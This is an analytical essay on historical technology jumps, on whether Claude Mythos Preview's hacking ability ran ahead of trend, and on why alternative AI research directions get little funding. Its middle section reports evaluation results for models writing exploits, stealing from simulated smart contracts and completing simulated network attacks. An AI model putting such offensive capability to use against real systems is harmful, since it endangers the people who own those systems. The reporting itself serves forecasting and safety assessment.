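Aircraft speeds had made no such leap. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, or 26 knots, which the record-holding liner was averaging by 1909. Grace calculates that if the machine could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Even that overstates its lead, because it compares a momentary top speed with an average over thousands of miles. The airspeed record had no jump worth more than ten years of progress until 1956.

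Early aircraft lacked range. The first ones flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing needed about 1,600 miles. Their gains in speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly that far, and then 16 years of gains counted at once. The size of the jump therefore depended on the length of the wait. If aircraft speeds rose in a straight line from 26 to 106 knots over those 16 years, a plane with enough range in 1911 would have crossed at about 66 knots, a jump of about 170 years.

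Alcock and Brown's 1919 transatlantic flight, made for a newspaper's cash prize, brought no sudden change for people buying tickets. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates mass air travel across the ocean to the landplane services that began in 1945. Before then, flying boats had carried a small number of rich and important passengers. By 1950, 312,000 people a year were crossing by air. Shipping lines made their money from paying passengers, and aircraft took another quarter of a century after 1919 to carry them in large numbers. That left plenty of time for competition to make progress on this measure gradual.

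The transatlantic telegraph is harder to reconcile with even the narrow version of Christiano's claim, because it brought a jump on a measure that people were trying hard to improve. People wanted faster news and were willing to pay for it, and the businessman Cyrus Field led five attempts in nine years to lay a cable. Before the first working cable in 1858, a message from New York to London took more than a week by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and it transmitted so slowly that a ship would still have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words, but its speed for a short message was about 2,000 years ahead of the trend.

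Competition couldn't smooth that jump because a cable that stops 50 miles short of Ireland carries no messages. Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version is almost as valuable did not hold in this case. His claim that competition smooths progress on a targeted measure needs the further condition that partial success earns a partial reward. Nuclear weapons don't meet that condition either, because they need a critical mass of material to work at all.

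Threshold jumps can at least be predictable. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the longest distance an unpowered projectile can travel is given by:

distance = (launch speed)² ÷ gravitational acceleration

To cover 1,600 miles, a ballistic missile must leave the ground at about 5 kilometres per second, which gives it a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots at the best launch angle. The fastest recorded ocean crossing by an aircraft before the missile age, in 1945, was at 288 knots. The first ballistic missile to cross an ocean was therefore bound to be more than 20 times as fast as any earlier crossing on record, however gradually rockets improved. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7, which first flew successfully in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots and was about 500 years ahead of the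 trend. A missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots to stay within a century of the trend, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

An observer could have done this calculation in the 1940s. Germany's V-2 rocket reached a height of 85 kilometres in 1942, which corresponds to a range of about 340 kilometres on the same simple assumptions. A rocket that flew 7.6 times as far would have to be only 2.8 times as fast. Physics set the minimum size of the jump, although the date of the first ocean crossing depended on how quickly engineers extended the range. Grace also argues that anyone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than aircraft could have forecast the jump, but would have missed it by looking only at the record for crossing the ocean.

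One of the ten large jumps involved no obvious threshold of this kind and looks a lot like the success of a neglected research direction. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature, and since 1911 physicists had been finding ones that worked at slightly higher temperatures. They mostly studied metals and alloys, and most thought the leading theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). In 1986 two researchers who had abandoned the conventional materials found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. The following year, a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, 140 years ahead of the trend.

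Physicists had been targeting that temperature for decades. Their work had made progress smoother within one family of materials, but it did not prevent a jump from another. There was also very little warning. By AI Impacts' measure, the ceramic of 1986 was 26 years ahead of the earlier trend, but that trend was so uneven that the researchers didn't count the result as a clear jump, and the unmistakable one came only a year later.

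The superconductor record then kept rising quickly, at 5.7 degrees a year compared with 0.41 before. This seems common. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a new method that jumps ahead will probably keep improving faster than the old one did, as happened with reasoning models after 2024.

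### Hacking skill in Claude Mythos Preview

Neither of the two AI trends in the historical study, chess and image recognition, jumped ahead by more than ten years of progress. But AI now moves too fast for a ten-year threshold to be very informative. A better test is whether a recent model has leapt ahead on a measure its developers weren't targeting, and by more than it improved on the measures they were targeting.

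Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the obvious candidate. Anthropic was so concerned about the model's hacking skill that it initially limited access to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and they attribute the skill to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision.

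In one test, models had to write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make a computer do something its owner has forbidden. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Even if hacking is "not explicitly trained", it isn't an untargeted measure in the way that altitude was for the Paris Gun. Programming is one of the skills AI firms work hardest to improve, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the same improvements help a model both repair flaws and exploit them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Hacking should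 then improve roughly in step with programming, unless a threshold prevents this.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the best public estimate of the jump. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly on exploits, into a single index and fitted a linear trend to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, was about three months ahead. Some observers saw no difference between the two models, partly because they compared scores already near the maximum and partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview.

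There is good evidence of a jump in exploiting flaws, but a jump in finding them is much harder to establish. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million worth of model use to look for flaws, so the increase may mostly reflect spending. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

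Even for exploits, the evidence for Christiano's distinction is weak. It predicts that a side effect should jump by more than the abilities developers target, but general ability also rose unusually fast at the same time. In the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its own broad index of capability and found that the later one was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where it placed the break. The model's own score was very uncertain because few existing tests were hard enough for it. Epoch AI's general index has also had a larger jump than seven months, since the first reasoning models were about nine months ahead of its earlier trend. Hacking may have improved a little more abruptly than other abilities in 2026, but the data don't show that it did.

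Size may explain part of both changes. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fit the existing trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. But thezvi also considers developers' renewed ability to increase model size to be effectively a break in the trend itself, and concludes that hacking ability has now crossed a threshold and become frightening.

The more general worry is that AI developers don't choose every ability their systems gain. Engineers design a bridge part by part, whereas a training program sets a neural network's parameters, with only high-level human input. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggests that developers may reach general intelligence by training on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to measure, hoping that the skills carry over to other tasks. Their intention to build something useful would then do little to prevent jumps,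 because they wouldn't be selecting directly for most of the system's abilities. Mythos Preview's exploits fit this description fairly well.

According to the same essay, if clever ideas mainly save compute, the steady growth of compute smooths progress, because a developer without the idea can use more chips instead. If ideas instead become more powerful as compute grows, an idea overlooked for ten years will have a much bigger effect when somebody finally tries it. The essay's tentative guess is that AI has been moving from the first situation towards the second, which would make jumps from overlooked ideas larger than the history of other technologies suggests.

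According to the essay, economic usefulness could still increase smoothly because people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities. A system that is bad at part of a job still earns money by doing the rest. This doesn't apply to an ability that has its effect without human help.

### Pass-or-fail scores

How sudden the advance in hacking looks depends heavily on how it is scored. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports three tests of Mythos Preview. One used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview achieved full control with 21 of them, while no other model did so with any in the standard set-up. Another test covered 898 flaws in a wider range of software, where Mythos Preview had 157 successes and Opus 4.6 had 15.

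The third test measured how much money models could steal from simulated copies of 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview stole $35 million and the next-best model about $20 million. Cheng and colleagues found that the amount Anthropic's recent models stole had been doubling every 0.7 months, and at that rate the gap represents less than three weeks of progress. On this measure Mythos Preview looks like the continuation of a steep trend, although its count of full takeovers looks like a departure from earlier models. The dollar comparison probably understates its lead, because Mythos Preview beat every contract in the test.

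A little arithmetic shows how one steady improvement can produce both impressions. Suppose that a task has 32 steps, that a single failure ends the attempt, and that each new model is half as likely as the last to fail at any given step:

| Chance of failing at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2.5% | 44% |
| 1.25% | 67% |

The failure rate falls smoothly, but someone who sees only completed attempts would see a model that almost never succeeds and, two generations later, one that succeeds nearly half the time.

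The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a real case with the same number of steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. The average number of steps therefore rose by a little over a third, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to 30%.

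The pass-or-fail score still matters, because an attacker who wants control of the whole network gets little from the first 22 steps. The average number of steps completed is better for forecasting skill, but completed attacks matter more for forecasting harm, and they can jump while skill rises smoothly. A forecaster who wants warning of such a jump should therefore track the average and work out what happens when a model can complete every step in sequence.

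The Decoder reports that in the institute's later tests, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a simulated multi-stage attack on a company. Nobody was defending the network, so models would presumably succeed less often against a well-defended company. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, compared two more recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on tasks of graded difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy tasks, from 15% to 30% on medium tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard tasks. Neither model solved any tasks in the top tier. The gains are large, but Sol could already solve some tasks at each of the three lower levels.

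Progress has also sped up on measures without a single pass mark, so scoring doesn't explain everything. The institute tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since beaten that projection. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model seven months ahead of the trend could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as expected, so even a short lead can make a large practical difference in AI.

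Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, has been faster still. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, so nearly 30 points depended on the set-up. The first and last scores alone don't show whether the rise of 78 points in eight months came in one leap or at about ten points a month. A low starting score is also expected on a new test designed to be easy for people and hard for current models.

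A rise that fast could quickly erase the lead of anyone trying to beat the large firms with a different kind of AI. In March 2026, an outsider whose method scored 50% on ARC-AGI-3, a measure no customer was paying for, would have been far ahead of every frontier lab, but two LLMs would have overtaken it by November.

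## Why some AI research directions get little money, and how little

An outsider who wants to beat LLMs with a different method needs years of funding, and LLMs keep improving in the meantime. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns stakes in several companies of this kind, lists the chance that frontier labs will overtake them among the main risks to investors. That risk is a good reason not to invest. Economists have given other reasons, which can leave a research direction underfunded, and some of these fit AI much better than others.

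### How much of an idea's value its inventor keeps

Suppose that an idea has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and costs 2 to try. An inventor who would keep 5% of the value can expect only 0.5, so nobody pays for the attempt, although society could expect 10. If secrecy and ownership of the necessary computers raise that share to 40%, the expected return is 4 and a lab pays. An attempt is profitable if:

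share kept > cost ÷ (chance of success × value)

In this case the inventor has to keep more than 20%.

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, by the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), gives the classic account of why the share is often small. Arrow imagined tests showing that a metal resists high heat. The discoverer might charge everyone who uses the metal for that reason. But another inventor who then tests chemically related metals is also using the discovery, and so is anybody who benefits from what that inventor finds. No patent law could enable the discoverer to charge all of them. Using an idea also tends to reveal it, and staff who change jobs take it with them. Buyers can't judge what an idea is worth until they hear it, and by then they don't need to pay for it.

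Arrow concluded that private firms spend too little on research, and that the shortfall is greatest for basic research, whose results are useful only for doing more research. He cited Richard Nelson's 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* as taking a similar view. Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) cites an estimate that innovations return about twice as much to society as to the innovators.

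The transformer, the network design behind almost every LLM, is an excellent example from AI. Researchers at Google Brain published it, and OpenAI then built its business on scaling it up. Google has also benefited from transformers, but it clearly did not keep most of their value.

The argument is strongest for ideas that are easy to copy. If a better learning algorithm fits in a few pages and runs on a modest number of ordinary chips, its inventor will struggle to profit from it. If it needs $10 billion of hardware, the few firms that own such hardware can keep much more of its value. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) find that firms choose some difficult inventions because they can keep a larger part of the value. Frontier labs might therefore prefer approaches that only they can afford, such as scaling up LLMs.

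Investors in 2026 don't behave as if a small company could keep only 5%. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced a company called Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. According to Radical Ventures, it raised $1 billion within four months and less than a year later was worth $32 billion, still without a public roadmap. A company that publishes nothing can keep more of its ideas, at least until its staff leave.

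Even a profitable idea has to compete with other uses of the same chips. In the example above, a lab that keeps 40% of the value earns 2 for every 1 it spends. If it can earn 3 for every 1 by improving its LLMs, it will do that first. The new idea would be equally attractive only if the lab could keep 60% of its value. The lab has to choose between the two only if its computing power is limited, and Radical Ventures reports that guaranteed access to compute for several years has replaced capital as the real constraint on new AI companies.

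Arrow also expected firms to avoid research because it is risky and because insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. He thought large firms could partly insure themselves by running many small projects. A lab that tries ten independent ideas, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 65% chance that at least one of them works. Venture capitalists spread their risk across companies in a similar way. Radical Ventures expects most of the new labs never to reach the frontier, but one that does might pay for an investor's entire portfolio. So I doubt that fear of risk keeps money from the better-known alternatives to LLMs, though it may keep money from projects without a famous founder.

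### Firms that would be replacing their own products

Arrow's second argument is that a firm that already dominates a market gains less from an invention than an outsider would, because part of the new profit replaces profit the firm was already making.

To see the size of this effect, suppose a product costs 60 a unit to make and the number of units sold is 100 minus the price. A monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 10, the monopolist charges 55, sells 45 units and earns 2,025, a gain of 1,625. Now suppose many competing firms make the product instead, and an outside inventor licenses the same invention to them. The inventor can charge a royalty of 45 a unit, which leads to the same price and sales, and gains the full 2,025. The table compares this with a minor invention.

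| Unit cost falls from 60 to | Monopolist gains | Outside inventor gains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 41 | 80 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 1.25 |

A monopolist has less incentive to invent than other firms do, and the gap is larger in absolute terms for a big invention but smaller in proportion, as Arrow proved for the general case. If an invention's profits would be so large that the old profits are trivial in comparison, a dominant firm has almost as much reason to pursue it as anybody else. The argument is therefore rather weak for an AI advance that would transform the world.

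It is weaker still because Arrow assumed a monopolist that no newcomer could challenge. Frontier labs have no such protection, as the frequent changes in which lab leads show. A lab that held back a better method to protect its LLM business would probably lose that business to a rival anyway. Established firms can neglect a new technology for other reasons. Clayton Christensen, for example, attributed the failures of leading disk-drive makers to listening too closely to their best customers.

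Arrow also found, more tentatively, a bias against major inventions. In the example, the minor invention leaves the price at 60, so the outside inventor collects the entire benefit. The major one lowers the price to 55, and buyers gain about 213 that the inventor can't collect. An invention could therefore benefit society by more than it cost and still lose money for its inventor.

### Races and crowds

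Bryan and Lemus also find that firms race to make discoveries that are easy but less valuable. A later paper, *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022), gives an example from a pandemic, in which a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug is worth 6. Whichever arrives second loses half its value, because the first has already dealt with much of the problem. Inventing the vaccine first yields 10 + 3 = 13, and inventing the drug first yields 6 + 5 = 11. Society is better off getting the vaccine first, as long as the delay doesn't do too much harm.

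Now suppose the drug is twice as easy to invent and delay costs almost nothing. The table applies their model to a firm whose rivals are all working on the vaccine.

| Firms in the field | Expected payoff from joining the vaccine effort | Expected payoff from switching to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.00 | 11.00 |
| 2 | 6.50 | 6.17 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 3.35 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.43 |

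A firm with no rivals will eventually collect both prizes, so it pursues them in the better order, but a firm with many rivals will probably get at most one and prefers the one it can win quickly. In this example, firms switch to the quicker prize once there are four of them. Higher rewards attract more firms, so a boom can speed up a field while sending it in a worse direction. A subsidy for every kind of AI research could have the same effect.

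Bryan and colleagues tested the idea on Covid-19 research from the first half of 2020, before governments began offering large subsidies for vaccines. They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines, and 17% more on novel compounds, if somebody had directed research for the benefit of society. If firms had received the full social value of their inventions, only a small part of the vaccine gap would have remained, which they put at 10.2%. At least in this case, racing mattered much less than the problem Arrow described.

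Hopenhayn and Squintani show that researchers can crowd into popular areas even if they collect all the value they create and no area produces results faster than another. Suppose one problem is worth 10 and another 6, and a researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either. Two researchers working independently on the same problem have a 75% chance of solving it. If one is already working on the first problem, a second adds 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to the expected value by joining, but could add 0.5 × 6 = 3 by working on the other problem. The newcomer still prefers to join, because half of the first problem's total expected value of 7.5 is 3.75. Of that 3.75, 1.25 comes out of the first researcher's expected winnings.

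AI labs release new models every few months, and a method that needs five years of work before it can compete is unattractive to a firm that might lose its customers within months. However, the racing model assumes that the quick project reduces the value of the slow one, as the drug does to the vaccine. Better LLMs do reduce the value of an alternative that would do the same jobs slightly more cheaply, but they would reduce the value of a system that could do things no LLM can by much less. I therefore think the racing argument explains why modest improvements on LLMs go unfunded better than it explains why firms would ignore something revolutionary.

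### Fashion and increasing returns

Markets can also pay for the wrong kind of technology while paying for plenty of research overall. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, discusses five causes:

- Some technologies harm people who have no say in the purchase, as fossil fuels do.
- Firms earn higher profit margins on some technologies than on others.
- Researchers give more prestige to some kinds of breakthrough.
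- Technologies differ in their effects on inequality, which markets ignore.
- Researchers and firms may fail to coordinate on a better approach.

He uses AI as his example of how prestige influences research. Many AI researchers regard matching human performance as the great goal, and he thinks this draws them towards automation and away from tools that help people work. His complaint is about what AI is for, and it gives no particular reason to think that a neglected kind of AI would be more capable than an LLM.

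The coordination problem is more relevant. Acemoglu's model allows for increasing returns, so that each scientist becomes more productive as others join the same direction. At one setting, a direction's output is proportional to the square of the number of scientists in it. If 90 scientists work on one direction and 10 on another, those in the larger group each produce nine times as much. A newcomer therefore has good reason to join the larger group, even though the two directions would be equally productive with 50 scientists each.

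This appears to contradict the simple spending model earlier in this report, in which an extra $10 billion buys far more progress in an empty field. Both are partly true. A popular direction has better software, more data and more people who already know how to do the work, but others have already made its easiest discoveries. A small team entering a neglected direction lacks that support and may not reach the easy discoveries, while somebody with $10 billion can pay for the support.

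Acemoglu concentrates on harms and profit margins because economists can measure them. He says it is harder to judge objectively whether an untried approach would do better or whether a popular topic is a fad. He also expects firms and scientists to be better than governments at experimenting with new methods. His work supports the general claim that markets can misdirect research, but it provides no test for identifying an underfunded direction in AI.

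### Chips that favour some algorithms

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, gave a more specific reason why AI researchers might overlook good ideas. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main example. Training them consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. General-purpose processors handle this badly because data has to pass one piece at a time through a narrow channel between the memory and the processor. Graphics chips, developed for video games and films, are far better at it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

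Chip designers have since optimised their products for neural networks, which may put other ideas at a disadvantage. Hooker cites a 2019 paper in which Paul Barham and Michael Isard discuss capsule networks, a design meant to help image recognition systems handle rotated objects and the way an object's parts fit together. Capsule networks use unusual operations that run reasonably well on ordinary processors but extremely slowly on the specialised chips. A researcher trying one would get poor results for the money, even if the idea was good.

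Building a chip for an unproven idea is expensive. Based on a 2019 estimate, Hooker says a chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. She adds that it is economically viable only if it stays in use for more than three years. That cost would no longer deter the largest firms, but the delay and the lack of evidence might. Nobody will build a chip for a method that has no impressive results, and the method may need the chip to get them.

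It is hard to say how many ideas have suffered in this way. Hooker admits that there is little data, since nobody can rerun history with different chips. Predictions about which ideas will suffer can also be wrong. For example, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers may lead the field to neglect text diffusion, which starts from noise and refines a whole block of text at once. Yet Radical Ventures lists a funded start-up, Inception Labs, that works on text diffusion, and supporters of the method argue that it makes better use of parallel hardware than writing one token at a time.

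Most of the well-funded alternatives to LLMs also seem to be neural networks, so they can use the same chips. The hardware lottery would then harm these alternatives less than it harms methods so different that nobody has founded a company to try them.

### Has AI research become narrower?

If these pressures are strong, published AI research should be getting less varied. The best-known test of this is *A narrowing of AI research?* by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022, first released in 2020). They searched 1.84 million scientific papers for work on AI and used a program to sort the abstracts into several hundred topics. They measured diversity in three ways. The first measure is how evenly papers are spread over the topics. The second also accounts for how different the topics are from each other. The third adds up those differences, regardless of how many papers each topic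 has.

By the first two measures, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, during the first years of the deep learning boom, and then stagnated from 2017. The paper's title would not lead a reader to expect that early rise. Some versions of the analysis show a later decline, but the data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

The comparison between companies and universities gives clearer results. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers from each group, and the papers involving companies were less diverse by every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, online recommendations and computing hardware for deep learning. They did relatively little work on symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, or on evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions.

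Not every university is a good place to pursue unusual ideas. After adjusting for the number of papers, Klinger and colleagues found that MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the institutions with the narrowest range of AI research topics, alongside Google and Microsoft. The estimates for individual institutions are very uncertain, but they fit the increasing returns in Acemoglu's model, because these universities have the closest access to the people and equipment used in the popular direction.

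A much newer study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), analysed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, a period that includes the LLM boom. It measured the difference between pairs of papers within each discipline on a scale from 0, for identical patterns of words, to 1, for no words in common. The average difference barely changed in physics and mathematics, but in computer science it fell almost in a straight line as papers became more alike. That fall began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021.

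Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. But their finding covers all of computer science, so it doesn't show that AI research itself has narrowed. If AI's share of the field grows, two papers chosen at random are more likely to both be about AI and therefore to share more words, even if AI research stays just as varied. That would also explain why computer science papers could become more alike in 2015 and 2016 while Klinger and colleagues found AI research becoming more diverse.

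Formatting may contribute too. In the biomedical papers, standard passages about licences and authors' roles caused much of an apparent loss of diversity. In computer science, the share of papers following a standard sequence of seven sections rose from 1% to 19%.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a position paper, goes further. It argues that the dominance of LLMs narrows the search for better methods, and that LLMs may be a local optimum, a design that no small change would improve even though a very different one would be better. Its evidence is that when a model predicts one token at a time, its errors compound as the output gets longer. This is a real difficulty, but the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has still been doubling every few months. The worry about a narrow search doesn't depend on this flaw.

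### The sums involved

Papers are cheap compared with computers, so a count of topics says little about money. The largest sums go into data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the spending plans that the four biggest investors had announced by the end of October:

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
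| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

The total is nearly three times what these companies spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). It averages about $2 billion a day.

Companies with other ideas have raised much less, though their funding would have seemed enormous a few years ago. The most prominent is probably AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who has long argued that LLMs can't lead to human-level intelligence. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun’s New Startup Raises $1.03 Billion for AI Beyond LLMs*. AMI Labs is developing world models, which predict how a situation will change and what effect an action would have, so that a system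 can plan. LeCun says early prototypes can tell when a video shows something impossible, such as a ball turning into a cube in mid-air, the Singapore Economic Development Board reports.

Ineffable Intelligence has also raised at least $1 billion. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, founded it to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human data. Hooker's own company, Adaption Labs, has raised much less, $50 million, to build models that keep adapting without expensive retraining (Kahn, 2026, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*). One of its methods leaves a large model's parameters unchanged and picks small add-on models to suit each request. This arguably improves existing models more than it replaces them.

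Radical Ventures reports that more than 40 "neolabs" raised $40 billion over three years. It uses the term for research start-ups whose founders typically come from large AI companies or leading universities. About $15 billion of new labs' funding went to those pursuing general intelligence, including World Labs, which builds world models and has Radical Ventures as an investor. The frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion since they began.

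| Funding | Amount | Time the four largest investors take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Adaption Labs, first round | $50 million | 36 minutes |
| AMI Labs, first round | $1.03 billion | 12 hours |
| New labs pursuing general intelligence | $15 billion | 7.5 days |
| All neolabs | $40 billion | 20 days |
| Frontier labs, total | nearly $400 billion | 200 days |

This table exaggerates how little the alternatives get, because capital spending is not a research budget. It pays for buildings, chips and electrical equipment, much of which serves customers or runs ordinary cloud services. Some of it even helps the start-ups, which need to rent computers. Radical Ventures says computing typically takes well over half of a neolab's spending.

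Comparing start-ups with frontier labs is fairer, because both raised their money from investors. The new labs pursuing general intelligence have raised about 4% of the combined total. That group includes teams that left frontier labs to build competing models, so the share going to alternative approaches is probably lower, excluding any work on them inside the frontier labs.

### Exploratory work inside the frontier labs

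Frontier labs don't publish how they divide their research compute between improving LLMs and trying other approaches, so outsiders can only guess. If the labs had spent 1% of the nearly $400 billion on other approaches, that would be $4 billion, more than a quarter of everything the new general-intelligence labs have raised. At 4%, they would have outspent those labs. Whether a direction is poorly or fairly well funded could therefore depend on a few percent of the frontier labs' spending.

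Large companies have paid for such work in the past. Silver spent years on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and LeCun worked at Meta from 2013 to the end of 2025 while publicly disputing that LLMs would lead to human-level AI. By Radical Ventures' count, Google DeepMind has produced more than 40 founders of new labs, more than the other three frontier labs it considers combined. This suggests that the company employed many people with ideas of their own.

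Their departures are harder to interpret. Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher at OpenAI, also left around the beginning of 2026 to work on new methods for continual learning. These people may have left because they couldn't get enough computing power for their projects, or simply because they could get a large ownership stake by leaving. In LeCun's case, Meta had reorganised its AI work in 2025 and was expanding its work on LLMs. But LeCun was also discussing with Meta how it might use AMI Labs' technology, for example in its smart glasses, so a large company can stop funding a direction itself and still have access to the results.

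### Public money

Arrow thought that governments or other funders who don't need a profit would have to support the research that industry underfunds. Some governments are now investing in alternatives to LLMs. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, backed Ineffable Intelligence alongside the state-owned British Business Bank. Sovereign AI offers start-ups capital, access to the country's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas. Singapore's state-owned Temasek invested in AMI Labs.

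In both cases, a government added money to a company whose famous founder had already attracted private investors. Sovereign AI says its investment is a way to keep ambitious companies in Britain. That may be a sensible goal, but it is different from backing a good idea that nobody else will fund. Arrow recognised that public funders have their own biases, and cited his colleague Charles Hitch's argument that governments tend to avoid risky projects.

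According to Hitch's comment on Arrow's paper, American aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money before the Second World War, and the Army Air Corps tested them and bought the best. Once development became too expensive for this, the Air Force began choosing between drawings. Companies naturally made optimistic claims, the Air Force favoured the most optimistic ones, and the winner then had no competition. A government that chooses one expensive alternative to LLMs based on its founder's plans could make the same mistake.

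### Who pays for which directions

The following table groups some research directions by who mainly pays for them. The grouping is rough, because a frontier lab may be working on any of these directions in secret.

| Main source of money | Research directions |
|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Larger LLMs, reinforcement learning applied to LLMs, longer reasoning |
| Start-ups | World models, learning from experience, continual learning, text diffusion, energy-based models |
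| Universities | Many symbolic methods, evolutionary algorithms, swarm optimisation |
| Almost nobody | Methods that need chips nobody has built, and probably detailed attempts to build an AI that learns as the brain does |

Energy-based models score complete answers against a set of requirements and search for the best one, whereas an LLM writes its answer token by token. Swarm optimisation searches for a solution using many simple agents that influence each other. The university row relies mostly on Klinger and colleagues' analysis of papers up to 2020, so start-ups may have begun working on some of those directions since then.

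The last row is the most uncertain because a direction with hardly any researchers also has hardly anyone to publicise it. Many neuroscientists study how the brain learns, for example, but few are trying to write down the algorithm and run it.

The directions in the second row may be underfunded, but people are working on them, so journalists and rival labs would probably notice if one began to improve very quickly. A complete surprise is more likely to come from a direction in the last two rows or from a secret project.

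### Neglected, or tried and found weak

Since most ideas are bad, calling a direction neglected requires some reason to think that researchers haven't given it a fair trial.

A poor score isn't enough to show that a method is worse. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that once a method becomes popular, its results improve because more people adapt it, tune it and find better ways to set it up. The field can then mistake popularity for quality. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each set-up of either one gives a score that varies randomly around 70, with a standard deviation of 4. Researchers try 1,000 set-ups of the popular method and ten of the other, and publish the best score for each. On average, the popular method will get 83 and the other 76, so readers would conclude that the popular method was clearly better.

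One can partly correct for this by giving both methods the same amount of tuning, each on hardware that suits it, and by looking at how fast a method improves with more money and computing power as well as its current score. A method that keeps improving from a low start may have been neglected. But if a method has barely improved after getting ten times the resources, it has probably had a fair trial, unless it lacks a specific ingredient that would change the result. Supporters of a failed idea can always propose such an ingredient, so they should say what it is and how to test it.

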